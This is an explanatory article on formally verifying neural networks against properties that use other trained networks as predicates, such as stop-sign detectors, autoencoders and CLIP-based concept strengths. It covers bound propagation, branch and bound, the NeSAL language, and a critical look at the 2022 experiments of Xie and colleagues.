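# Logical specifications that use neural networks as predicates

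## How a neural network is checked against a logical property

In neural network verification, researchers try to prove mathematically that a trained neural network always behaves in a stated way. They express this behavior as a logical specification, or property, which is a formula that is either true or false of the network. Most properties that researchers have verified relate a network's numerical inputs to its numerical outputs. Some requirements do not fit that form because they mention things, such as stop signs, that nobody knows how to define in numbers. One remedy is to put a second neural network, such as a stop-sign detector, inside the formula and use its output to decide whether the condition "there is a stop sign" holds. Logicians call such a true-or-false condition a predicate.

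### A rule that pixels cannot express

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) considers a network that drives a car. The network receives pictures from the front camera and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. It must output "decelerate" as soon as a stop sign appears in view.

A person understands that rule at once, but the network's input is only a long list of pixel values. A formula over those values would have to describe every stop sign a camera could record, at every position, angle, shape and colour. Xie and colleagues point out that anyone who had such a formula could program a detector directly from it, without machine learning.

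People train neural networks on examples when they can't define the task, so there is no full definition of correctness to verify the network against. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of telling dogs from cats, and Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives that of telling a handwritten 2 from a 7. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, concludes that verifiers should instead check particular properties that someone can write down.

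Sometimes a property is easy to write in terms of a network's inputs. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Their five inputs are physical measurements such as distance, angle and speed. One property limits the score that a network may give to one of its advisories when a slow intruder is at least 55,947 feet from a fast aircraft. An engineer can write this down because distance is one of the inputs, whereas no single pixel in an image represents a stop sign.

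### Networks and properties as mathematics

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it. The layer multiplies the list x by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants b, which gives z = Wx + b. It then applies an activation function to each entry of z. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

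A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each unit that computes one such value is a neuron. The final layer usually skips the ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights, and verification keeps them fixed. The network is then a function f from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, and we can inspect every detail of it.

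A property of f usually has two parts. The precondition P describes a set of inputs, and the postcondition Q describes acceptable outputs:

for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

Local robustness is by far the most studied example. It is defined for an image x₀ that the network correctly classifies as class c, and a small number ε. The precondition is that every pixel of the input image x lies within ε of the same pixel in x₀, and the postcondition is that class c still has the highest score. Albarghouthi works through an example with images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and sets ε to 0.1. Even if each pixel could take only 256 grey levels, more than 10^1,000 different images would satisfy the precondition.

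Robustness is the closest that constraints on pixels can come to the stop-sign rule. An engineer could photograph one stop sign and require the network to output the command "decelerate" for every image within ε of the photograph. A verifier can check this property, but the proof would cover only tiny variations on that photograph, so a sign on another street would need its own proof.

### The search for a counterexample

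No program can run a network on every image in such a set. A verifier therefore turns the question round and searches for one input that breaks the property:

is there an input x such that P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails?

The verification query is a list of constraints: the precondition, the equations of every layer, and the negated postcondition. For robustness, the negated postcondition is that some other class scores at least as high as c. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the query is unsatisfiable (usually written "unsat"), which proves the property because no input violates it. If some values do satisfy them, the query is satisfiable, and those values include a counterexample, an input on which the property is false. These terms confuse newcomers because "unsatisfiable" is the answer the engineer hopes for.

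A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, whose entrants include tools that lack soundness or completeness. SobolBox samples the input set and answers "unsat", meaning that no counterexample exists, if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. Its developer labels this method unsound. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, looks for a counterexample, tries one quick method of proof and otherwise answers "unknown". It proved 544 properties in the main track, against 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

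A sound verification method can also be implemented incorrectly. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, although the winner gave only one. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that many solvers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. A proof about the exact function may therefore not hold for the deployed network.

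### One neuron between −1 and 1

A single neuron can illustrate all the main techniques. Let its input x range from −1 to 1 and let its output be y = max(x, 0). Suppose the property to check is that y is always within 0.25 of either 0 or x. This is true because y always equals one of the two. The techniques let a program prove it without trying every x.

The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which computes limits on the neurons' values one layer at a time, starting from the limits on the input. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, gives limits of 0 and 1 for y in this example. These limits are correct, but they leave out how y depends on x. For instance, the pair x = −1, y = 1 is within the limits on x and y, even though the neuron never produces it.

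An exact description needs two cases:

- x ≤ 0 and y = 0 (the neuron is off)
- x ≥ 0 and y = x (the neuron is on)

Within each case the constraints are linear and easy to solve, but the number of cases doubles with each neuron whose input could be either negative or positive. A network of 300 neurons, the size of those in ACAS Xu, therefore has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

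Ehlers introduced a way to cover both cases at once. If the neuron's input lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l below zero and u above it, then every real pair of input and output satisfies three linear inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the third constraint becomes y ≤ (x + 1)/2. The three constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two lower edges are exactly the input-output pairs the neuron can produce, and the rest of the triangle contains pairs it cannot. A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that allows everything a network can do and may also allow things it cannot. This relaxation covers a quarter of the area that the interval bounds allow.

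Proofs that use a relaxation are sound because if the relaxation contains no counterexample, the network has none either. However, a relaxation can contain counterexamples that the network does not have. For example, the point x = 0, y = 0.5 lies inside the triangle and violates the property, since 0.5 is more than 0.25 away from both zero and x. This is a false alarm because the real neuron outputs 0 at x = 0. The verifier cannot determine from the triangle alone whether the property holds.

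The verifier splits the problem into two cases. When x ≤ 0, y equals zero, and when x ≥ 0, y equals x. The property holds in both cases, which together cover every value of x, so the proof is complete.

This procedure is branch and bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe it for whole networks in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* and show that several earlier methods are special cases of it. They first express the property as a margin, a number that is positive whenever the property holds. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the relaxed network. If the bound is above zero, the property holds for the case being checked. If the verifier finds an actual input with a negative margin, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the case in two, either on the sign of one neuron's input or on the range of one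 of the network's inputs, and computes new bounds for each half. These bounds are usually tighter because each half is smaller. At worst, the verifier splits every neuron, and each remaining case is then linear and has exact bounds. The proof of completeness in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) relies on this limiting case.

Good bounds can make splitting unnecessary. In a small network from Bunel and colleagues, s is the sum of two inputs, each between −2 and 2. One neuron computes a = max(s, 0), another computes b = max(−s, 0), and the output is −a − b. The task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Interval arithmetic puts a and b each between 0 and 4, which only guarantees that the output is at least −8. The triangle inequalities give a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2. Adding them gives a + b ≤ 4 for every s, so the output never drops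 below −4. Interval arithmetic fails here because it treats a and b as independent, when both depend on s and cannot be 4 at the same time.

The leading tools of 2026 still work this way and run the bound propagation on graphics processors. In the contest's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Some queries can still take too long to settle. When one of the organisers ran the same tool on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

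### Proofs, tests and monitors

Engineers mostly evaluate networks by testing, which means running them on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Each test shows only whether the network is right on that input. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A network could pass on 10,000 test images and fail on another that differs from one of them only by a slight change in shade.

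A runtime monitor is a program that evaluates the property while the system is in use. For the stop-sign rule, it would run a detector on each camera frame and raise an alarm whenever the detector fires and the driving network does not decelerate. This needs one pass through each network per frame, so it remains practical for networks far too large to verify. But it covers only the frames that arrive, and the alarm comes only after the car has failed to brake. Some monitors also check states the system has not yet reached. The one in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), meant for control systems on which full verification does not scale, computes a region containing the states the system could reach next and runs a small verification over that region during operation.

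A proof covers inputs that nobody has recorded yet, provided they lie inside the precondition. Outside it, the proof is silent.

### The files that go into a verifier

A verifier usually takes two files. The first holds the trained network, its layers and weights, in a format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). The second holds the query, in a language called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, names that begin with X stand for the network's inputs and names that begin with Y for its outputs. For the neuron above, a query about whether the output can ever reach 1.5 comes down to three constraints:

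```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
```

The answer is "unsat", which proves that the output stays below 1.5. The VNN-LIB file describes the violation, so whoever writes it has to negate the property by hand. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the format's shortcomings, along with the length of its files. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB when the input is an image.

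A more important limit for the stop-sign rule is that VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes a single network with one input and one output. The rule needs two networks, one that drives and one that detects stop signs. Researchers have got around this by merging several networks into one ONNX file before verification, but Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not what the deployed system runs. Xie and colleagues had already designed a language, NeSAL, for properties that call other networks, and VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows a query to declare more than one network.

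## What a neural predicate is and the roles it can play

A neural predicate turns a network's output, such as a stop-sign detector's score, into a condition that is true or false. It consists of a trained network g, which Xie and colleagues call a specification network, and a condition C on that network's output:

p(x) is true if and only if g(x) satisfies C

The property constrains the behaviour of f, the network under verification. In the stop-sign rule, f drives the car, g detects stop signs, and C could be "the score is at least 0.5". Changing C changes the predicate, even with the same detector. For example, raising the threshold to 0.9 usually makes the predicate true of fewer images.

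### Turning an output into true or false

The form of the condition depends on what g outputs.

| Output of g | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One score | g(x) ≥ t | The stop-sign score is at least 0.5 |
| One score per class | g_c(x) > g_j(x) for every other class j | "Stop sign" has the highest score |
| A measurement | a ≤ g(x) ≤ b | The estimated distance to the next car is between 5 and 20 metres |
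| A copy of the input | d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε | The copy differs from the image by at most 0.1 at every pixel |
| An embedding | cos(g(x), q) ≥ t | The image's embedding is close to that of the words "stop sign" |

An autoencoder is a network g that compresses an image x and then tries to rebuild it. After training on road scenes, it usually rebuilds road scenes well and other images badly, so a small reconstruction error d(x, g(x)) suggests that the image resembles the training data.

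An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for an image, arranged so that similar images get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Vision-language models such as CLIP have one encoder for images and another for text, and training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption close together. An engineer can therefore obtain the vector q by typing a phrase, without collecting labelled images.

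The target can also be a set of reference images. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding. In its example, the reference images show an object that a robot has not yet grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames the distance is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the predicate "not grasped" is true in the first three frames and false in the fourth, when the robot has grasped the object.

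### Four roles, and what a detector's mistakes do in each

In the stop-sign rule, the predicate is the antecedent, the "if" part of a conditional:

if g(x) ≥ 0.5 then f(x) = decelerate

If the detector misses a real stop sign (a false negative), the antecedent is false, so the property holds whatever f does, even if the car accelerates. With a false positive, such as a red balloon detected as a stop sign, the property requires f to brake, and a verifier may report a counterexample that engineers would not consider a fault.

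Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, quantify false negatives with γ, the probability that an input contains the concept and the detector misses it. A proof then gives a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that f also behaves safely on the detector's training images. This guarantee can look stronger than it is when the concept is rare, because γ is a share of all inputs, not just those that contain the concept. If one frame in 50 shows a stop sign and the detector misses one sign in 20, γ is only 0.001, so the guarantee is 99.9% even though the proof leaves out 5% of the stop signs.

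A predicate can also be the consequent, the "then" part:

if f(x) = truck then g(x) ≥ 0.5

Here g detects wheels, and the property requires wheels in every image that f classifies as a truck. The output of f now determines which images the property constrains, and g determines whether they pass. A false positive from g hides a violation, because g detects wheels that are not there. A false negative produces a false alarm. In either role, the dangerous mistake is the one that makes the conditional true when it should be false. Negation affects which mistake that is. In "if there is no stop sign, do not brake", a false positive removes an image from the requirement.

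An autoencoder usually serves to restrict a property P to familiar inputs:

if d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε then P(x, f(x))

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and few people care how a driving network responds to noise. The restriction is meant to exclude such inputs, but it also excludes a real photograph taken in fog if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly, and it keeps any noise that the autoencoder rebuilds well. A smaller ε excludes more noise and more real photographs. Engineers can also describe realistic inputs with a generator, a network that produces images.

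In the remaining role, g is a reference that f must match:

for every input x in the region, d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ ε

This is useful when f is a compressed copy of g that has to run on a small device. The property has no antecedent, so it constrains every input in the region, including those g gets wrong. If g scores a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, f must give it nearly the same scores. A verifier would report a correct answer from f as a counterexample if its scores were too far from g's.

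Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, avoid this by asking for less. They try to prove that f is right wherever g is right, throughout a small region around a given input. Where g is wrong, f may do anything. Let c be the correct class, j another class, and m_f(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) the margin by which f prefers c, with m_g(x) defined likewise. It is enough to prove, for every j, that

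m_f(x) − m_g(x) > 0 for every x in the region

If g's margin is positive, f's margin is larger and therefore positive too. The test is stricter than the claim it supports, since it fails when g's margin is 5 and f's is 4, even though both networks are right. Baninajjar and colleagues apply the method to medical classifiers, including epileptic seizure detectors, where a compressed network has to run on a wearable or implanted device.

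### Detectors that read the network's own layers

A specification network can take the values of neurons inside another network as input, instead of pixels. Cheng and colleagues studied a network from the carmaker Audi that takes camera images and computes the next point a car should drive to. The network was too large to verify from the pixels onwards, so they trained a small classifier to recognise "the road bends to the right" from the values of neurons near the end of the network, and verified only the layers after that point.

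The proof also needed limits on those neurons' values, which Cheng and colleagues took from training images of a stretch of the German A9 motorway. The proof holds only while the values stay within those limits, so a monitor has to check them as the car drives. Within the limits, they proved that the network's suggested steering is never far to the left when the classifier reports a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it is never straight on. For another concept, traffic in the adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to late layers discarding information that the network's output does not need.

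Shared layers make the query smaller, but they make the detector more likely to repeat the mistakes of f, the network under verification. If the early layers of f fail to pick up a half-hidden stop sign, a detector that reads the later layers will probably miss it too. The antecedent would then be false on the image where the car fails to brake. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid such systematic errors. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) object in *Attack logics, not outputs* that entirely separate networks need more training and lose the connection to what f has learned.

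A separate detector is better for checking whether a car brakes for stop signs. A detector that shares layers with the network being checked can test whether that network's answer is consistent with the concepts the network has encoded.

### Con_spec: comparing concepts inside a classifier

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language called Con_spec for questions of this second kind. It has two basic conditions, which users combine with "and", "or" and "not". The condition predict(c) is true when the classifier's answer is class c. The strength predicate con₁ > con₂ is true when the first concept is more strongly present than the second. A typical property is

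if predict(truck) then wheels > ears

Mangal and colleagues read it as a check that the classifier answers "truck" for the right reasons. Comparing two concepts avoids choosing a threshold. The language also defines hasCon(wheels), which is true when the wheels concept is stronger than every other concept on a chosen list.

Con_spec does not specify how to compute a concept's strength. Mangal and colleagues computed it with CLIP. For each concept, they wrote dozens of captions, such as "a photo containing a metallic object", and averaged the captions' text embeddings into one vector q. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine similarity between q and the image's embedding.

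Their classifier was ResNet18, an image network whose last layer computes ten class scores from an embedding w of 512 numbers. Putting CLIP's image encoder into the verification query would have made it far larger. Instead, they fitted a map z = Mw + d that converts ResNet18's embeddings into approximations of CLIP's. The comparison "wheels > ears" then becomes

z · q_wheels / ‖q_wheels‖ > z · q_ears / ‖q_ears‖

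Both cosines also divide by the length of z, which cancels. The remaining expression is linear in w, as is the classifier's last layer. A solver needed at most a few seconds per property.

The images came from RIVAL10, a dataset with ten classes and labels for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons. There were 522 comparisons across all ten classes, and the researchers tried to verify only those that held on more than 95% of the training images.

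For each class, they recorded the smallest and largest value of each of the 512 numbers in w and searched the resulting box for counterexamples. They also tried smaller boxes, 11 for trucks and 10 for cars, each around a group of images that activate similar neurons. All the properties held together in only three of these smaller boxes, each of which contained a single point. When CLIP itself was the classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every property in every region they tried.

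These counterexamples are weak evidence against the classifiers, because a box in embedding space contains many points that no photograph produces, and Mangal and colleagues often traced violations to such noise. The proofs are also weak evidence for the classifiers, because a proof about a single point shows no more than a test on one image.

The map also affects what a strength predicate means. ResNet18 classified one test image of an aeroplane as "ship", while CLIP classified it as "plane". When Mangal and colleagues converted ResNet18's embedding with the map and gave it to CLIP's classifier, the result was "ship". The predicate therefore describes how ResNet18 encoded the image, which may not match what the image shows. CLIP's scores can also be unreliable. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports failure rates of 40–50% in tests of whether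 they separate images with a concept from images without it.

Even a proof of the conditional does not show that the classifier used the wheels to recognise the truck. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) test which concepts a classifier relies on by erasing concepts from the embedding and running the rest of the classifier again. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the answer when all others are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the answer, so that classifier can recognise a ship from its surroundings. A property comparing "metallic" with "ears" would not reveal this.

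Strength predicates can also flag likely errors without proof. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, evaluate all the comparisons among the 18 RIVAL10 concepts on a new image. They check whether the resulting pattern of true and false values is more similar to the patterns for correctly classified images or to those for misclassified ones. This method detected both ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks with about 80% accuracy.

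### Rules that can be partly true

A threshold discards information, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "true". Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, keep the scores and use fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. In one version, the product logic, the connectives are:

- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = ab
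- a or b = a + b − ab
- if a then b = 1 − a + ab

One paper attaches small concept detectors for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to two trained object detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. Its main rule is that a body part belongs to a person, and the rule is evaluated at every pixel. If the arm score is 0.9 and the person score is 0.2, the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28. If the arm score is 0.55 and the person score is 0.45, it is about 0.70. Thresholding the scores at 0.5 before applying the rule would make both pixels count as equally serious violations.

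Low truth values helped find images in which the object detector had missed a person. For EfficientDet, the best fuzzy version ranked an image with a missed person above one without about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for true-or-false logic and 50% for guessing. For Mask R-CNN, the better of the two detectors, the figure was only 63%. The method is a monitor that scores rules on supplied images, despite the word "verification" in the paper's title.

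Dankworth and colleagues use fuzzy logic to search for violations. Fuzzy truth values change gradually with the pixels, so a program can compute which small changes to an image make a rule less true. One of their rules is

if red and octagonal then stop sign

where "red" and "octagonal" are classifiers attached to hidden layers. A counterexample shows only that the outputs conflict. The network may have failed to recognise a stop sign, or the "red" classifier may have fired at a grey one.

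They then retrained networks on the images they found. In one experiment, they pasted a coloured rectangle into traffic-sign images as a misleading clue to the class. Before retraining, one network, a vision transformer, had an F1 score of 0.13 (F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1). Retraining on ordinary attacks, which only try to change the class, raised this to 0.93, and retraining on rule violations raised it to 0.94. But the network retrained on rule violations did considerably worse against further ordinary attacks, scoring 0.68, while the one retrained on ordinary attacks scored 0.89.

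### DeepProbLog and neural certificates

The term "neural predicate" has another meaning in logic programming. In DeepProbLog, a language from 2018, a neural predicate turns a network's outputs into probabilities of logical facts. Suppose a program adds the digits in two images. The network gives the first image a 0.9 chance of being 3 and a 0.1 chance of being 5, and the second a 0.8 chance of being 5 and a 0.2 chance of being 3. The probability that the sum is 8 is then

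0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If the training label is "8", the system adjusts the network's weights to raise this number, so the network can learn to read digits from sums alone. The system uses the logic to train the network and to answer queries about particular images. Verification keeps the weights of g fixed and checks whether a property holds for every input in a set.

Neural certificates look similar because they also put a second network inside a formula. Control engineers use a Lyapunov function V to show that a system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step until the system reaches the target. Take a system that halves a number x at each step, with zero as the target. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute a suitable function:

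V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

Each step halves V, so all the conditions hold. A barrier function B is used in a similar way to prove safety. It must be at most zero on every starting state and positive on every unsafe state, and no step may take the system from a state where B is at most zero to one where B is positive. The system then never reaches an unsafe state.

A certificate only has to satisfy these inequalities. Once a verifier has proved them for an accurate model of the system, it doesn't matter how V was trained or whether its values correspond to anything people recognise. The outputs of a stop-sign detector also have to match people's judgements of what counts as a stop sign.

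## The first language with neural predicates, and what its experiments found

In 2022 Xie and colleagues published the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, or NeSAL, and tried it on small networks that classify handwritten digits and traffic signs. They describe it as the first neuro-symbolic approach to formal verification that they know of. In 2019 Cheng and colleagues, whom they do not cite, had already used a trained classifier as the "if" part of a property. But that method only handled properties of one fixed form, and the classifier was attached to the network it helped to check. NeSAL is a general language in which a property can use any number of separately trained networks and combine their outputs with ordinary logic.

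### The form of a NeSAL property

Xie and colleagues modelled NeSAL on Hoare logic, a notation from 1969 for reasoning about programs. A statement in Hoare logic gives a condition that holds before a program runs, then the program, then a condition that must hold afterwards. In NeSAL, the "program" is a list of network runs:

```
{ precondition on the inputs x₁, ..., xₙ }
y₁ ← h₁(x₁) ∧ ... ∧ yₙ ← hₙ(xₙ)
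{ postcondition on the inputs and on the outputs y₁, ..., yₙ }
```

Each h is either the network f being verified or one of the specification networks. The expression y₁ ← h₁(x₁) means that y₁ is the output of h₁ on input x₁, and ∧ means "and". The property is true if the postcondition holds for every choice of inputs that satisfies the precondition.

Both conditions are formulas that combine comparisons of real numbers using "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". They cannot contain "for every" or "there is", and the only "for every" is the one that covers the whole property. NeSAL therefore cannot express, for example, the requirement that every photograph of a sign has some brightness at which f recognises it.

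The stop-sign rule looks like this:

```
{ x₁ = x₂ }
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{ y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate }
```

The precondition ensures that both networks receive the same image. Without it, x₁ and x₂ could be different images, so if g output "yes" for even one image, f would have to output "decelerate" for every image. The words "yes" and "decelerate" are shorthand for comparisons between output scores.

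A NeSAL precondition can refer only to inputs, so the detector's output appears in the postcondition, even though it is the "if" part of the rule. A condition inside the postcondition can also connect networks in series. If the postcondition begins "x₂ = y₁ →", the rest applies only when the second network's input equals the first network's output.

To restrict a property P to familiar inputs, Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder g:

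```
{ true }
y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x)
{ d(x, y₂) ≤ ε → P(x, y₁) }
```

The precondition "true" allows every input, and writing x in both runs has the same effect as x₁ = x₂. The restricted property lies between a local property, which covers inputs near a chosen one, and a global property, which covers every input, including noise. Any counterexample to the restricted property also violates P on an input that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

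Local robustness needs no specification network at all. It compares two runs of f, one on a fixed image x* and the other on a nearby image x:

```
{ d(x*, x) ≤ ε }
y* ← f(x*) ∧ y ← f(x)
{ y* = y }
```

Here y* and y are the classes that f gives to the two images. A fairness property has the same form. Its precondition is that two people's data differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex, and its postcondition is that f gives both people the same answer. A counterexample is a pair of inputs.

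### Who would supply the specification networks

A property that names a stop-sign detector is of no use until somebody has one. Xie and colleagues suggest three sources.

The simplest option is for engineers to train the detector themselves. They should use different data, and preferably a different architecture and training settings, to keep the detector from making the same mistakes as f.

The second source is a public repository. Xie and colleagues expect that researchers and interested companies could share specification networks the way researchers already share standard datasets, for instance on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. As a start, they put the networks from their experiments on GitHub.

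The third is a regulator or certification body, such as Germany's TÜV, which could issue reference networks to guarantee a minimum standard for safety-critical products. Every manufacturer would then have to meet the same exact requirement, which is hard to achieve with a rule written in words. But the reference network's mistakes would also become part of the requirement. If the network missed snow-covered stop signs, a car could meet the requirement without braking for them.

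The experiments tested only the first source. Xie and colleagues describe one of their detectors as trained by an authority, but they trained all the networks themselves.

### A solver with three additions

Xie and colleagues modified Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to check NeSAL properties. Geng, Le and colleagues explain in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) that Marabou extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and repeatedly corrects one that lies outside its bounds. Marabou also corrects variables whose values are inconsistent with an activation function, such as a ReLU output of 2 for an input of −1.

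The standard version of Marabou accepted queries about one network only. The modified version, called the Neuro-Symbolic Verifier or NSV, has three additions:

- an input language that accepts several networks and a NeSAL property
- a record of which variables and constraints belong to which network
- reports of counterexamples that involve the inputs of several networks

The solver's core needed no substantial change, because a list of constraints can contain the equations of two networks instead of one. Xie and colleagues considered this a main advantage of their approach, since later improvements in solvers would also help verify neuro-symbolic properties.

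### The experiments of 2022

Xie and colleagues used two collections of images. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark contains about 52,000 pictures of 43 types of sign, of which they used the first ten. They checked three properties.

P1 is a simplified stop-sign rule, in which f names what is in the picture instead of steering a car. If the detector g recognises class c, then f must answer c:

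```
{ true }
y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x)
{ y₂ = 1 → argmax(y₁) = c }
```

The expression argmax(y₁) stands for the class with the highest score.

P2 uses an autoencoder. If the autoencoder rebuilds the image to within ε at every pixel and f answers c, then the confidence of f must exceed δ. With n classes, the confidence is

confidence = (score of c) − (sum of the other scores) / n

For example, if the digit 7 scores 15 and the other nine digits' scores add up to 20, the confidence is 15 − 20/10 = 13. Xie and colleagues describe P2 as requiring f to classify familiar images correctly and with high confidence. But the formula covers only the confidence and doesn't refer to the true class, so a network that confidently classifies a 7 as a 1 satisfies P2 on that image.

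P3 requires two networks to give nearly the same scores on every input, with no score differing by more than ε.

All the networks were small, as their layer sizes show ("3 × 10" means three hidden layers of ten neurons each):

| Property and images | Inputs | Hidden layers of f | Outputs of f | Hidden layers of g | Outputs of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, digits | 784 | 3 × 10 | 10 | 3 × 10 | 2 |
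| P2, digits | 196 | 1 × 10 | 10 | 1 × 10 | 196 |
| P3, digits | 784 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 3 × 20 | 10 |
| P1, signs | 256 | 3 × 12 | 43 | 3 × 5 | 2 |
| P2, signs | 256 | 1 × 10 | 43 | 1 × 10 | 256 |
| P3, signs | 256 | 3 × 35 | 43 | 3 × 35 | 43 |

The largest pair has 210 hidden neurons, fewer than the 300 in a single ACAS Xu network. Xie and colleagues also shrank the images to keep the queries manageable, reducing the digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 14 × 14 for P2 and the traffic signs to 16 × 16 for all three properties. Each sign network has 256 inputs, one per pixel, so it receives no colour information.

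The table also shows that the experiments did not fully follow the advice on architecture. In P1 for digits, f and g have hidden layers of the same sizes. P3 is meant to compare networks of different architectures, but its two networks also have the same layer sizes.

Each round had 220 tasks per set of images. P1 had ten tasks, one per class. P2 had 200, one for each combination of ten values of ε (0.05 to 0.14) and 20 values of δ (1 to 20). P3 had ten, one for each of the same values of ε. Five rounds with newly trained networks, on two sets of images, gave 2,200 tasks. Each task had a limit of 1,800 seconds on a computer with an Intel Core i5 processor and 8 GB of memory.

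On the digits, NSV ran out of time on one P1 task and found a counterexample in every other task. On the traffic signs, it proved P1 in all 50 tasks and found a counterexample in every P2 and P3 task. Those 50 were the only proofs from the 2,200 tasks.

Xie and colleagues attributed the many counterexamples to training, since they had done nothing to make the networks satisfy the properties. Failure was to be expected for P3, which required two separately trained networks to match to within 0.14 on every score, even for images of pure noise.

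The number of tasks also makes the evidence look broader than it is. P2 accounts for 2,000 of the 2,200 tasks, and its settings overlap. For the same networks and class, a counterexample at ε = 0.05 and δ = 1 is a counterexample at all 200 settings, because a larger ε admits more images and a smaller δ requires less confidence.

The 50 proofs are harder to interpret. In the extended version of the paper, from March 2022, Xie and colleagues suggest that f satisfied P1 because the traffic-sign images had low resolution. In the version published that July, they add that g probably failed to detect the class at that resolution. In that case, P1 would hold only because its "if" part was never true. Neither version reports how accurately f or g classified the test images.

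Xie and colleagues wanted to show that an existing solver could check neuro-symbolic properties and that the counterexamples would be more useful. They say they were not trying to measure NSV's speed, its performance on very large networks or how it compares with other verifiers on ordinary properties. The experiments did show that an existing solver could check neuro-symbolic properties, since NSV settled all but one of the tasks.

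### Counterexamples with and without the autoencoder

For the second point, Xie and colleagues removed the autoencoder from P2. The new property requires f to be confident whenever it answers c, on any image whatsoever:

```
{ true }
y₁ ← f(x)
{ argmax(y₁) = c → confidence > δ }
```

This property refers to only one network, so they could check it on the digit networks with the original Marabou. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. Cheng and colleagues had encountered the same problem with camera images. When they allowed every possible pixel value, verification always produced counterexamples far from anything a camera would record, such as images without texture, and experts rejected them.

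With the autoencoder in place, the counterexamples that Xie and colleagues show look much more like handwritten digits. An engineer can learn more from such images because they point to weaknesses that might appear when the network is in use.

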